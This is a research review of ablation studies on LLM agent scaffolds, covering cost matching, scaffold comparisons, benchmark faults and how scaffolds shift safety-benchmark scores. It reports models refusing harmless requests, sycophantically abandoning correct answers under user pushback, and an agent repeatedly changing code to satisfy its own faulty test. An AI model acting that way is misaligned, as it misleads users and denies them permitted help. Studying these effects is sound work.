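Two systems with the same token limit can still produce different amounts of text. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares a single agent with a sequence of agents under the same limit on reasoning tokens. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 100 tokens, the sequence answered 46.2% of the questions correctly and the single agent 33.3%. But the sequence also wrote 527 words of visible text, which the limit did not cover, while the single agent wrote 138. With a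 limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent scored higher, 55.1% against 50.7%. The researchers matched the requested limits because they considered the reported token counts unreliable.

Budget matching is needed to show that a module's content, and not its budget, produces the gain. A developer who wants to know how deleting the module would affect a working product needs to delete it without matching the budget, so that the comparison includes the money saved.

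### Simple retries against Reflexion

Reflexion faced this kind of comparison soon after its publication. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) ran it on HumanEval together with two other agents: LDB, which debugs a program by following its execution, and LATS, which searches through alternative programs. They also tested three simple baselines:

- Retry calls the same model up to five times, until a program passes the example tests in the problem description.
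- Warming does the same but gradually raises the temperature from 0 to 0.5, so that later programs differ more from the first.
- Escalation starts with a cheap model and switches to a more expensive one each time a program fails.

Over five runs of each agent, warming did not differ significantly in accuracy from the best complex agent. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS over 50 times more. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that it was still unclear whether reflection and debugging help agents write code, and they suggest that harder tasks such as SWE-bench might show a benefit.

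This seems to conflict with Reflexion's Rust ablation, in which retrying without reflection did not improve results. But the agent in that ablation revised its failed program and relied on its own tests, while the retry baselines started afresh and used tests supplied with the problem. The Rust problems were also harder, so a fresh attempt was less likely to succeed. The two results suggest that reflection has to outperform both revising the failed program without reflection and starting afresh.

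### What large comparisons of scaffolds add

Some of the same researchers later built a shared system for running agents and recording their costs. For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 agent runs that cost about $40,000 in total. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent cost $1,577 and another $171, though their accuracy differed by only two points. They attribute the difference in cost to the scaffold, but the more expensive agent used Claude Sonnet 4 and the cheaper one used GPT-5, so the model may explain part of it.

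A cleaner comparison kept the model fixed and replaced a scaffold built for the benchmark with a general-purpose one. The specialised scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 cases on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, and in 11 of 12 on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. The general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 cases.

The leaderboard also includes an automated review of the agents' logs. Runs in which an agent checked its work were more likely to succeed. This correlation can't replace an ablation, because an agent may check its work more often when a task is going well. The shared system removes many differences in set-up, but most of the leaderboard's scores come from single runs because repeating them would have cost too much, so the variation between runs is unmeasured.

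*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models with three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved and the tokens used per solved task, including tokens from failed attempts.

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus | Tokens | MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
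| OpenCode | 50% | 1,148,000 | 46% | 1,547,000 |

For each model, pass rates differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, while token use differed by a factor of about 40. Fifty tasks are too few to show that the scaffolds were equally good. The paper's separate counts of solved tasks give slightly different pass rates, which put the largest gap at 10 points.

The factor of 40 is uncertain too, because the scaffolds report tokens differently. The totals for OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK include text that the scaffold resends every turn. Goose reports only a single total, roughly 700 tokens per turn with Qwen, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. A turn's prompt normally contains instructions, tool descriptions and the history, so Goose's total probably omits much of that text. The totals for OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK are easier to compare, and they differ by a factor of 1.4 with Qwen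 and 1.8 with MiniMax.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports a similar pattern on many more tasks. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 1.3 million with another, but its largest significant difference in accuracy between scaffolds was 1.7 points. Across the three models, the scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in success. Such a small share can still include useful gains. If two scaffolds solved 47.5% and 52.5% of the same tasks, the choice of scaffold would explain only 0.25% of the variation. Another model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower with one scaffold than with the other two.

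### Prompts and models that suit the full agent

Developers usually write and revise an agent's prompts while all its modules are present. When an experimenter deletes a module, the remaining prompt may still refer to it, or the deleted text may have contained the only clear statement of the task, as in Self-Refine. The ablated agent then loses points that a small edit would restore. In a fair comparison, the experimenter puts the same effort into tuning both versions, using tasks that don't count toward the final scores.

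Training can favour one version in the same way, and editing the prompt will not fix that. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, published in December 2025, compares the leaderboard team's own scaffold for CORE-Bench Hard with Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% with Claude Code and 42% with the team's scaffold, while the older Opus 4.1 scored 42% with Claude Code and 51% with the team's scaffold. The team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned the newer model to work with Claude Code, or that detailed instructions written for weaker models now hinder stronger ones.

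Each score on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard comes from one run on 45 tasks. The reversal for Opus 4.1 is therefore a difference of four tasks and could be chance. The 16-task gap for Opus 4.5 and the contrast between the two models are both too large to be chance.

Other evidence is mixed. Devstral-2, a coding model, solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified with Bjarnason and colleagues' minimal scaffold and 34.9% with a richer one called R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview, which its developers had trained with R2E-Gym, scored only 3 points higher with that scaffold than with the minimal one, and at temperature zero it scored slightly lower with R2E-Gym. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no advantage for Anthropic's or OpenAI's own scaffold over METR's default ones. Still, habits from training can distort an ablation, as they did for the smallest Nemotron, so it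 helps to repeat the test with a model from another developer.

### Faults that affect one version more than the other

A fault that affects all versions equally may have little effect on a comparison. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but left their ranking almost unchanged.

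Faults that affect one version of an agent more than another can create or hide an effect. The server error in Starace's GAIA study ended runs only with the planner scaffolds, and Liu's agents without tools had no command for submitting an answer. For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and colleagues had to discard a customer-service agent because its worked examples included tasks from the benchmark. Removing those examples would have lowered its score for reasons unrelated to how useful examples normally are. They also warn that an agent may fail silently when it exceeds a provider's request limit, and that the benchmark then counts the failure as a wrong answer. An agent with a module that makes extra model calls is more likely to reach the limit.

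Limits on computer memory and time can have the same effect. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the same Claude model and scaffold scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with unlimited computing resources than with strict limits. Raising the limits to as much as three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes, and the change in score was small enough to be due to chance. Above that level, agents could also install large software packages or run heavy tests that the tighter limits had ruled out. A module that encourages such tests could therefore look harmful under tight limits and helpful under loose ones. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set the limits in version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

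Grading errors can also penalise the better version. Claude Opus 4.5's score with Claude Code rose from 78% to 95% after the leaderboard team corrected grading errors, some of which had rejected valid but unexpected solutions. The team noticed these errors only once an agent was strong enough to find such solutions. Answer formats cause a related problem in safety tests (see "Effects on conduct and on safety scores").

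### What an ablation report should state

- What the experimenter removed or replaced, including any command, instruction or stopping rule that went with it, and how often the module ran in the full agent.
- The number of tasks, the runs per task, and the paired difference with a confidence interval that allows for clustering by task.
- The smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect, and how many comparisons the experimenter made.
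- The model calls, tokens, money and time that each version used, with cached tokens listed separately, and the result against a plain agent with at least the same budget.
- How much tuning each version received, on which tasks, and whether the model's developer trained it with the scaffold.
- The exact model version and settings, the limits on turns, time and memory, and the number of crashes, timeouts and refused requests in each version, with the rule for scoring them.
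- Where to find the trajectories, so that others can check for faults.

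## What a lost ability says about how the agent works

If an agent scores lower without its memory module, even in a fair ablation, that doesn't prove the module does the agent's remembering. Neurologists since Broca have drawn the same kind of conclusion from brain damage, and their debates have identified several ways in which it can be wrong.

### Removing transistors from a known chip

Nobody can check a theory of brain function against the original design, so Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the method on a system that engineers understand completely, the processor of an early Atari games console. They simulated its 3,510 transistors, removed them one at a time, and recorded whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any one of 1,560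 others stopped all three games, and removing any one of the rest stopped only one or two.

If removing a transistor stops only Donkey Kong from working, a researcher who did not know the chip's design might call it the "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call such a finding "grossly misleading", because each transistor carries out a simple operation, such as part of an addition, and a game fails if it needs that operation. They suggest the results would mean more if the chip repeated a single operation, so that each removal tested one function. Agent benchmarks, like the games, combine several operations. A SWE-bench repair involves searching, reading, editing and testing, so a researcher cannot tell from a lower score which of these got worse.

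### Single and double dissociation

In a single dissociation, damage impairs one task and leaves another almost normal. Chater and Ganis (1991) point out that both tasks may use the damaged part, but one may demand more of it. The pattern therefore doesn't show that the tasks depend on different processes, although researchers once took it as evidence that they do. For example, removing an agent's memory module might impair a 100-step repair but not a seven-step one simply because the longer repair requires the agent to remember more.

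A double dissociation adds a second ablation with the opposite effect. Suppose removing an agent's planner lowers its score on scheduling but not on recall, while removing its memory lowers recall but not scheduling. If scheduling were just a harder test of the same component, both removals should lower scheduling more than recall.

Even a double dissociation does not prove that two abilities depend on separate modules. Donkey Kong and Space Invaders can run on the same general-purpose chip, yet disabling some transistors stops only the first game and disabling others stops only the second. After systematically damaging a simple electrical system, Chater and Ganis argue in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* that double dissociations will typically not reveal a system's modules. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater considers two tasks whose mechanisms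 overlap almost completely. Damage to the small part they do not share could still impair one task without the other.

Kadlec and van Rooij recommend looking for a stronger pattern called a reversed association, in which scores on two tasks rise together across some conditions and move in opposite directions across others. This pattern is enough to infer that at least two processes are involved, but not to identify what they do.

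### When another part takes over

An unchanged score is also ambiguous, because an agent can compensate for a removed component by keeping notes in files or planning in its ordinary output. Healthy brain regions sometimes take over the work of damaged ones in a similar way.

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied this in SWE-agent, whose instructions contain a four-step plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, write the fix, and validate it. When they deleted the plan, Devstral-small still went through the steps in much the same order. GPT-5 mini also kept most of them, though it often skipped the test that reproduces the bug. Both solved only slightly fewer SWE-bench Verified tasks. Two DeepSeek models mostly went straight from finding the code to editing it, and DeepSeek-R1's success rate fell much further. Some agents therefore needed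 the written plan to follow the procedure, while others largely followed it without the plan.

Information can also survive in more than one place. *Experience Rot* (2026) describes tasks that agents solved only 3% to 10% of the time without experience from an earlier task. The experimenters stored this experience in the conversation, in a memory file, as entries retrieved from that file, or as a reusable script with notes. Outdated experience lowered success in all four forms, so the agents were using it in each one. To show that an agent does not need a function, an experimenter has to remove every part that could supply it, which is why removing one module at a time misses redundant modules (see "When modules interact: factorial designs and Shapley values").

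### Damage that spreads to intact parts

Damage to one brain region can also disrupt a distant, healthy region that depends on it, which neurologists call diaschisis. Something similar happened when Liu and colleagues removed only the reproduction step from the plan. In 349 of the 497 tasks, DeepSeek-R1 wrote tool calls as plain text that the scaffold could not execute, and repeated errors eventually ended the runs. Adding a harmless final step, a summary of the changes, led to the same fault in 413 tasks. The lower score after the removal therefore mainly shows that this model's tool use was sensitive to changes in the prompt, and it is weak evidence about the value of reproducing bugs.

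An agent may also need a module only to keep its loop running. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) examines two coding agents with parts of their history deleted. In the eight versions of one agent that solved fewer than 60 tasks, 33 to 100 runs got stuck repeating themselves, compared with two to five when the history was complete. In the six versions of the other, mini-SWE-agent, that solved fewer than 35 tasks, 38 to 94 runs ended without a patch. These agents may still have been able to write the repairs, but many of their runs never reached that point. The same problem arises with the 1,560 transistors whose removal stops every game, because we can't learn how a chip would have played a game it cannot start.

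### Names that do not match functions

In *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited an open-source agent system whose developers had named its 25 modules after mental functions, such as causal reasoning and theory of mind. They traced each module's result through the code. The results of 18 modules never reached the system's output, and none of the other seven affected its decisions. The causal reasoning module identified the direction of cause and effect correctly half the time, no better than guessing. Another module, named after a theory of consciousness, gave 200 different inputs the same "consciousness score".

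The system never did any causal reasoning, so removing its causal reasoning module would probably leave its performance unchanged. Someone who trusted the module's name might wrongly conclude from this that the tasks do not require causal reasoning.

A useless module can also appear to matter. The system's "holographic memory" retrieves entries no better than chance, but it resets a random number generator that other modules share, so removing it could change their behaviour. The planner solved one of 36 test problems as supplied and all 36 after the researchers fixed five bugs. Because of those bugs, an ablation of the original planner would not have measured the value of planning.

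The audit covered one system in full and one module of another, so it cannot show how common such mismatches are. Language models made the initial judgements, but experiments on 11 of the 25 modules contradicted none of them.

### Near-decomposability

Compensation and spreading damage both occur because the parts of a system affect one another. In 1962 Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, described "nearly decomposable" systems, whose parts affect one another so weakly that researchers can study them almost separately.

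His example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If Tᵢ is the temperature of cubicle i, then

rate of change of Tᵢ = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ × (Tⱼ - Tᵢ)

The coefficient rᵢⱼ measures how easily heat flows between cubicles i and j. It is large if they share a partition within a room, small if a room wall separates them, and zero if they do not touch. After a few hours, each room reaches an almost even temperature, nearly independently of the others. Over several days the rooms affect one another, but only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict how those temperatures change.

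The ordinary software in a scaffold comes close to this ideal. A programmer can test the code that stores memories without running the planner, and the two modules exchange only text. But that text usually ends up in one context window, where the model processes it all together. A retrieved memory can change how the model interprets the plan, and both can change its next tool call. The walls in Simon's example slow the flow of heat, so each room is nearly independent for a while, but a shared context window doesn't keep the modules' text separate even during a single call to the model.

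Separate contexts restore part of the barrier. A subagent that starts with a fresh history and returns a short report affects the main agent mainly through that report, much as a room affects its neighbours only through its average temperature. But both agents may run on the same model and share its weaknesses, and they may edit the same files. Near-decomposability is therefore a matter of degree, and large interactions between modules are a sign that an agent has little of it.

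The language model itself may also contain modules. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a double dissociation in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. When the model was asked to explain how heat ages a rubber band, disabling neurons associated with language introduced grammatical errors but left the physics correct, while disabling neurons associated with physical reasoning did the reverse. These modules may not correspond to a scaffold's planner or memory.

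### Explaining an agent by its modules

Agents are in some ways much easier to study than brains. The modules' inputs and outputs are mostly readable text, and an experimenter can delete one sentence, restore it, and repeat the test. The experimenter can also copy a run at a chosen step and continue it with and without a module. Jonas and Kording mention a demanding standard for understanding a part, which is to describe its inputs, outputs and operation so accurately that an artificial part could replace it. Much of a scaffold meets this standard, since a programmer could rewrite a memory store from its specification.

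The objection is that most of the processing happens inside the model, and nobody can describe that processing by ablating the agent's other components. An ablation might show that the model can't repair a program without a test result, but not how it gets from the error message to the repair. Readable text, such as a plan, can also remain in the prompt throughout a run without affecting any action.

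Explaining an agent by its modules is therefore most useful for showing what information the model had and when. Claims about what the model did with that information need further evidence, and several agent studies have done more than delete a module and compare scores.

### Dissociations between an agent's memories

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 copies of an agent on a simulated island for 30 hours with no assigned task. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and recorded what they learned in text files. The researchers then gave the agents four goals and erased selected knowledge from some of the files.

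One agent had discovered that throwing a rock hard enough creates new blocks. Without any mention of this technique, it built an average of two towers instead of six, and its scores on the other three goals did not change significantly. A second agent had learned to throw blocks in mid-jump, which sends them higher. With this technique erased, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the island's highest point. But the agent placed more objects there when that was the goal, probably because it went back to a slower but more reliable method.

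Together, these results form a double dissociation between building towers and throwing blocks. They come from two agents with different notes, but neuropsychologists also usually compare different patients. Having only five runs per goal for each version is a more serious limitation. For a difference to be statistically significant, one version has to score higher in at least 23 of the 25 possible pairings of runs, so moderate effects could have gone undetected in the "unchanged" scores. The experiment also separates two entries in an agent's memory rather than two modules.

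*Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (2026) reports a different failure for each whole memory store removed from its agent. Without the record of past events, the agent repeated a location check. Without stored facts about consent, it made two calls that broke policy, and without working memory, it lost track of all six unfinished obligations. These failures are distinct but few, and they follow almost directly from what the designers put in each store.

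Different modules can also affect different measures of performance on the same task. In *MemoCoder* (2025), removing a coding agent's planner made its first attempts less accurate. Removing retrieval of past solutions had no significant effect on first attempts, but with Qwen2.5-32B it lowered the share of problems solved within ten attempts from 63.6% to 57.6%. This fits the idea that the planner improves the first draft and retrieval helps with later ones. For a full double dissociation, removing the planner would also have to leave the ten-attempt result unchanged.

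### Corrupting a module's content

An experimenter can test whether an agent uses the content of a memory by corrupting the text instead of deleting it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* with four agent designs that store experience either as full records of earlier runs or as short lessons.

One of these designs, ReasoningBank, stores only lessons. Deleting them lowered its success rate on all four groups of tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. But the success rate barely changed when Zhao and colleagues altered key details in the lessons, substituted irrelevant advice, or replaced the text with meaningless symbols. An ordinary ablation, which only deletes the lessons, therefore can't show that the agent learns from them. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the gain may come from superficial features,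 such as the presence of a block of text.

Agents did use full records of earlier runs. In two other designs, emptying these records or replacing them with records of unrelated tasks lowered scores on most benchmarks. In some cases scores did not fall because the model already knew enough without the records. On one set of factual questions, Qwen3-32B scored 62% with intact records and 63% to 65% with every corrupted version.

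Short lessons could also do harm. On some WebArena tasks, an agent succeeded without lessons but failed with them. For the two Qwen models, distraction from the user's goal accounted for 61% to 87% of these failures, depending on the website.

*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) reports the opposite result for notes that an agent writes during a task. The experimenters copied each run at the point where the scaffold first cleared the context, then continued the copies with the original notes, blank notes, or notes of the same length from another task. Success fell by 14.1 percentage points with blank notes and by 11.5 with the wrong ones, so most of the benefit came from the notes' content. The two studies are compatible because notes about unfinished work contain facts that the model cannot get from its training, while general advice often repeats what it learned there. This agent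 had also been trained to use its notes.

Wrong content can mislead an agent as well as deprive it of information, so it helps to test deletion too. *StateWise* (2026) compares correct, corrupted and deleted versions of a single record in 150 cases. Deleting a corrupted record reduced the harm it did but left the agent without information it needed to finish the task. In Cloos and colleagues' study, one agent had wrongly recorded that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them. Erasing this belief let it build taller towers. A higher score after deletion can therefore mean that the memory module works but contains an error.

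Irrelevant text serves as a placebo. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) gave six models a memory about houseplants before testing which news outlets they cited. This memory had no detectable effect on average, whereas some memories with relevant content had a detectable one. Two of the models may have responded to the houseplant memory, but the paper did not correct these results for multiple comparisons.

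Plans need the same controls, and *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) recommends using filler text and shuffled plans. Liu and colleagues changed the content of the plan in SWE-agent and found that performance was worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. This suggests the models were using the plan, although DeepSeek-R1's broken tool calls account for part of the drop.

### Checking the trajectory for the predicted change

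If a module has a particular function, removing it should also change the agent's actions in a predictable way. For example, if the plan's reproduction step leads an agent to write tests before it edits the code, removing the step should make such tests less common. Liu and colleagues checked this by automatically labeling each action with a step of the plan. On a sample of 320 actions, these labels agreed almost perfectly with those of two human annotators.

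Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less often when the plan left out only the bug-reproduction step than when they had no plan. They also solved notably fewer tasks. The incomplete plan apparently suppressed a step the models would otherwise have taken by habit. The lower score alone could also have meant that the models reproduced bugs only when the plan included that step.

Trajectories can also explain why removing a module sometimes helps. Without the plan, GPT-5 mini solved 34 tasks that it had failed with the plan, though only four of these differences held up in repeated runs. In the cases the researchers inspected, the model had followed the plan, written an incorrect test, and then repeatedly changed its code to satisfy that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct repair.

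An agent may solve a benchmark task without using the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, mini-SWE-agent solved 14 tasks with all tool output deleted, so it never saw the contents of a file. It may have worked from the bug description or reproduced the published fix from its training data.

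## Effects on conduct and on safety scores

Most of the ablations so far measured whether an agent finishes its task. Ablations can also measure whether it refuses a harmful request, agrees with a user who is wrong, or takes an action that nobody authorised. Developers usually test such conduct by questioning a model without a scaffold, and the results may not hold once the model runs inside one.

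### Four safety benchmarks under three scaffolds

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, put the same questions to six models directly and through three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 scored answers. The questions came from four benchmarks:

- BBQ tests social bias with questions about people from different groups. In half of them the passage gives the answer, and in the other half the correct option is that nobody can tell.
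- TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.
- A sycophancy benchmark asks for an opinion after the user has revealed their own. An answer counts as safe if it resists the pressure to agree.
- XSTest and OR-Bench together supply 375 harmless requests that sound alarming, which the model should answer, and 125 harmful ones, which it should refuse.

The ReAct scaffold gave the model a calculator, a notepad and a tool for searching the prompt. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the draft answer for bias, sycophancy, falsehood and other faults, and the first copy could revise it once. The map-reduce scaffold split each question into sub-questions, sent them to separate model calls (workers), and combined the results.

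Gringras decided in advance to treat any average effect within 2 percentage points of zero as negligible. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold met this standard, each lowering the share of safe answers by 0.8 points from 75.9%. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). The table gives each model's change in points. Gemini's figures leave out sycophancy because a different version of the model had answered those questions.

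| Model | Direct score (%) | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | -15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 | -0.8 | -3.9 | -6.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0 | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 | -2.8 | -3.9 | -6.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | -2.0 | -1.3 | -15.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6 | -2.3 | -0.2 | +0.8 |

The multi-agent scaffold's average effect is small because its effects on different benchmarks cancel out. The scaffold raised the TruthfulQA score from 83.5% to 87.6%, but lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions whose passage states the answer. The critic was instructed to look for bias, and the agent more often said the answer could not be determined, even when the passage gave it. BBQ counts such overcautious answers as failures, as it does prejudiced ones.

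The map-reduce average also combines different kinds of change. The score fell by 19.3 points on TruthfulQA and about 8 on BBQ, but rose by 8.4 on XSTest and OR-Bench. Three-quarters of the requests in those last two benchmarks are harmless, so an agent can score higher by refusing fewer requests of both kinds, harmful and harmless. GPT-5.2 improved by refusing 37.1% of the harmless requests instead of 57.1%, but Llama 4 got worse at refusing harmful ones, with its refusal rate falling from 94.4% to 83.2%.

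### How map-reduce loses the answer options

Suppose a passage describes an old man and a young man waiting for a bus, and the question is which of them was forgetful. The options are the old man, the young man and "cannot be determined". Map-reduce handles it as follows:

1. One model call receives the whole question and writes sub-questions, such as which of the two is more likely to forget things.
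2. Each worker receives one sub-question and answers it.
3. A final call, the reducer, receives the original question, its options and the workers' answers, and chooses an option.

In this example, the worker's input omits the option "cannot be determined", so the worker may well answer with a stereotype. The reducer's input includes that option, but also the worker's confident answer.

Gringras traced this loss in 150 map-reduce runs. Answer options appeared in 75 inputs to the splitting step and 75 inputs to the reducer. They appeared in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of the 148 to the second and 5 of the 125 to the third.

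To test whether the lack of answer options caused the lower scores, Gringras added the options to every worker's prompt, with a note to consider them. Five models answered 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA questions. The table gives the number of safe answers out of 200.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
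| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. Across all five models, it recovered 103 of 173 lost answers (about 60%). The experiment does not isolate the effect of the options, because the note also told the workers what to consider and may have helped. A small comparison with DeepSeek also suggests that workers do better when they see more of the original question. On 50 BBQ questions, Gringras's map-reduce lowered accuracy by 28 points, while a version built with the LangChain framework, whose workers also saw the original question, lowered it by 4.

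Longer reasoning does not explain the loss. When Gringras asked five models to reason at length in a single call, their scores changed by -0.4 to +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30 points on the same questions.

The wording of a review step can change scores even when the scaffold's structure stays the same. In another experiment, all six models were run in chains of four calls that differed only in their instructions. BBQ accuracy stayed within 4 points of the direct result with neutral instructions, but aggressive instructions to look for bias lowered it for every model, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral. Aggressive warnings about misconceptions raised every model's TruthfulQA score, by up to 18.7 points. An ablation that removed the whole review step would have combined the effects of the extra calls and these instructions.

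### Multiple-choice and open questions

Map-reduce turned multiple-choice questions into open ones for the workers, so Gringras also measured the effect of question format without any splitting. Five models answered 220 questions in both formats. The set included safety questions, factual questions about AI, and questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The table gives the percentage of safe or correct answers.

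| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0 | 76.0 | -1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4 | 76.2 | -9.2 |

On the safety benchmarks, question format alone moved scores by about 5 to 20 points and changed which model looked best. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic in multiple-choice form, scoring 57.1% against 42.1% for Opus, but Opus did better in open form, scoring 75.0% against 60.0% for GPT-5.2.

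These differences come partly from the scoring. A program reads the chosen letter in the multiple-choice version, while another language model judges the open answers and may be more lenient. The format also can't directly explain the map-reduce result, since open questions raised scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA and map-reduce lowered them. The open answer was final in the format experiment, whereas the reducer in map-reduce had to turn answers to several smaller questions back into one of the original options. When three workers each received the full question instead, the total number of safe or correct answers hardly changed in either format.

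Scoring rules can also distort comparisons between scaffolds. Under map-reduce, 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice responses contained no readable answer, and Gringras counted them as unsafe. Excluding them reduces Opus's loss on the multiple-choice benchmarks from 14.7 to 10.7 points. A program that detected refusals by keyword would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For DeepSeek, it turned a gain of 3.6 points on borderline requests into a loss of 14.2 points.

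### Opposite effects on sycophancy

Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by only 0.4 points. But on the same questions, the share of independent answers fell 16.8 points for Opus, from 49.0% to 32.2%, and rose 18.8 points for Llama 4, from 11.0% to 29.8%.

One possible reason is that the sub-questions sometimes repeat the user's politics or values. Opus's sub-questions did so for about half of the items and Llama 4's for about a quarter. Across five models, the final answer was sycophantic 74.6% of the time when the sub-questions repeated these details and 60.3% when they did not. Gringras found this pattern after the fact and did not test whether removing the details changed the answers, so the items where they appear may be ones that draw more sycophantic answers anyway.

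Llama 4 may have improved its score without becoming more independent. When asked directly, it agreed with the user so often that random answers would have scored higher. A scaffold that only weakened the correlation between the user's opinion and the final answer would produce the same improvement.

### When the user pushes back

A second study seems to contradict the small average effects. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, had six older models judge whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with half of each. Each model judged every review under four conditions, which makes 4,800 judgements. One condition asked only once. In the others, the model received a further message after its first answer:

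- The user asked whether it was sure and told it to reconsider.
- The user said that it was wrong and asserted the opposite of whatever it had answered.
- The prompt asked for three reasons on each side, then for a final judgement.

The table averages Jittham's results over the six models, in percent.

| Condition | Called genuine | Changed its answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked once | 59.8 | – | 60.4 |
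| Asked to reconsider | 62.8 | 7.8 | 58.6 |
| User disagreed | 70.9 | 25.4 | 54.2 |
| Listed reasons | 65.8 | not reported | 56.9 |

Jittham concludes that feedback loops in agents amplify sycophancy. The main evidence is a rise in "truth-bias", the share of reviews called genuine, which is a poor measure of agreement with the user. When a model had called a review genuine, the user insisted that it was fake, so giving in would lower truth-bias. The share of changed answers is a better measure, and it was much higher after an objection than after a neutral request.

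The published numbers are also inconsistent. Jittham gives the average rise in truth-bias as 12.8 points, but the six models' results average 11.2. On average, 19.4% of judgements changed from right to wrong and about 6% from wrong to right, which should lower accuracy by about 13 points, not the reported 6.3. GPT-4.1 first called only 15 of the 200 reviews fake, then changed 31 answers. At least 16 of those changes must have been from genuine to fake, so its truth-bias should have fallen, but the paper reports a rise of 4 points.

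Accuracy would likely fall somewhat even if the models gave in at random. They were right about 60% of the time, so changing a random quarter of their answers would lower accuracy by about 5 percentage points, by Zhang's formula for revision (see the section on reflection).

Even if the figures were consistent, the two studies would measure different things. Gringras kept the user's message fixed and changed how the scaffold processed it. Jittham added a new message in which the user disagreed, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of an extra turn from the effect of the pressure in it. Jittham's test also had no tools or agent loop. The results suggest that a scaffold which repeatedly asks users for comments gives them more chances to talk the model out of a right answer. They do not show that reflection or any other module makes a model more sycophantic when the user says nothing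 further.

Memory can carry a user's opinion forward even if the user doesn't repeat it. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) compared three memory systems with leaving the earlier conversation in the prompt, a substitution ablation like the one in MemoryArena. The users held plausible misconceptions about science, medicine or morals. The memory systems raised sycophancy in every comparison, by up to 40%. Bensal and colleagues trace most of the increase to the step that extracts short notes from the conversation, because the notes kept the misconception and dropped the text that corrected it.

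### Disposition and opportunity

An agent without tools cannot misuse them. If an experimenter removes an agent's email tool and the number of leaked messages falls to zero, the agent has lost the opportunity to leak, and its disposition, meaning what it tends to do when it has the chance, may be unchanged. For tools, the two parts can be written as a product:

share of requests with an unsafe call = share with any call × share of those that are unsafe

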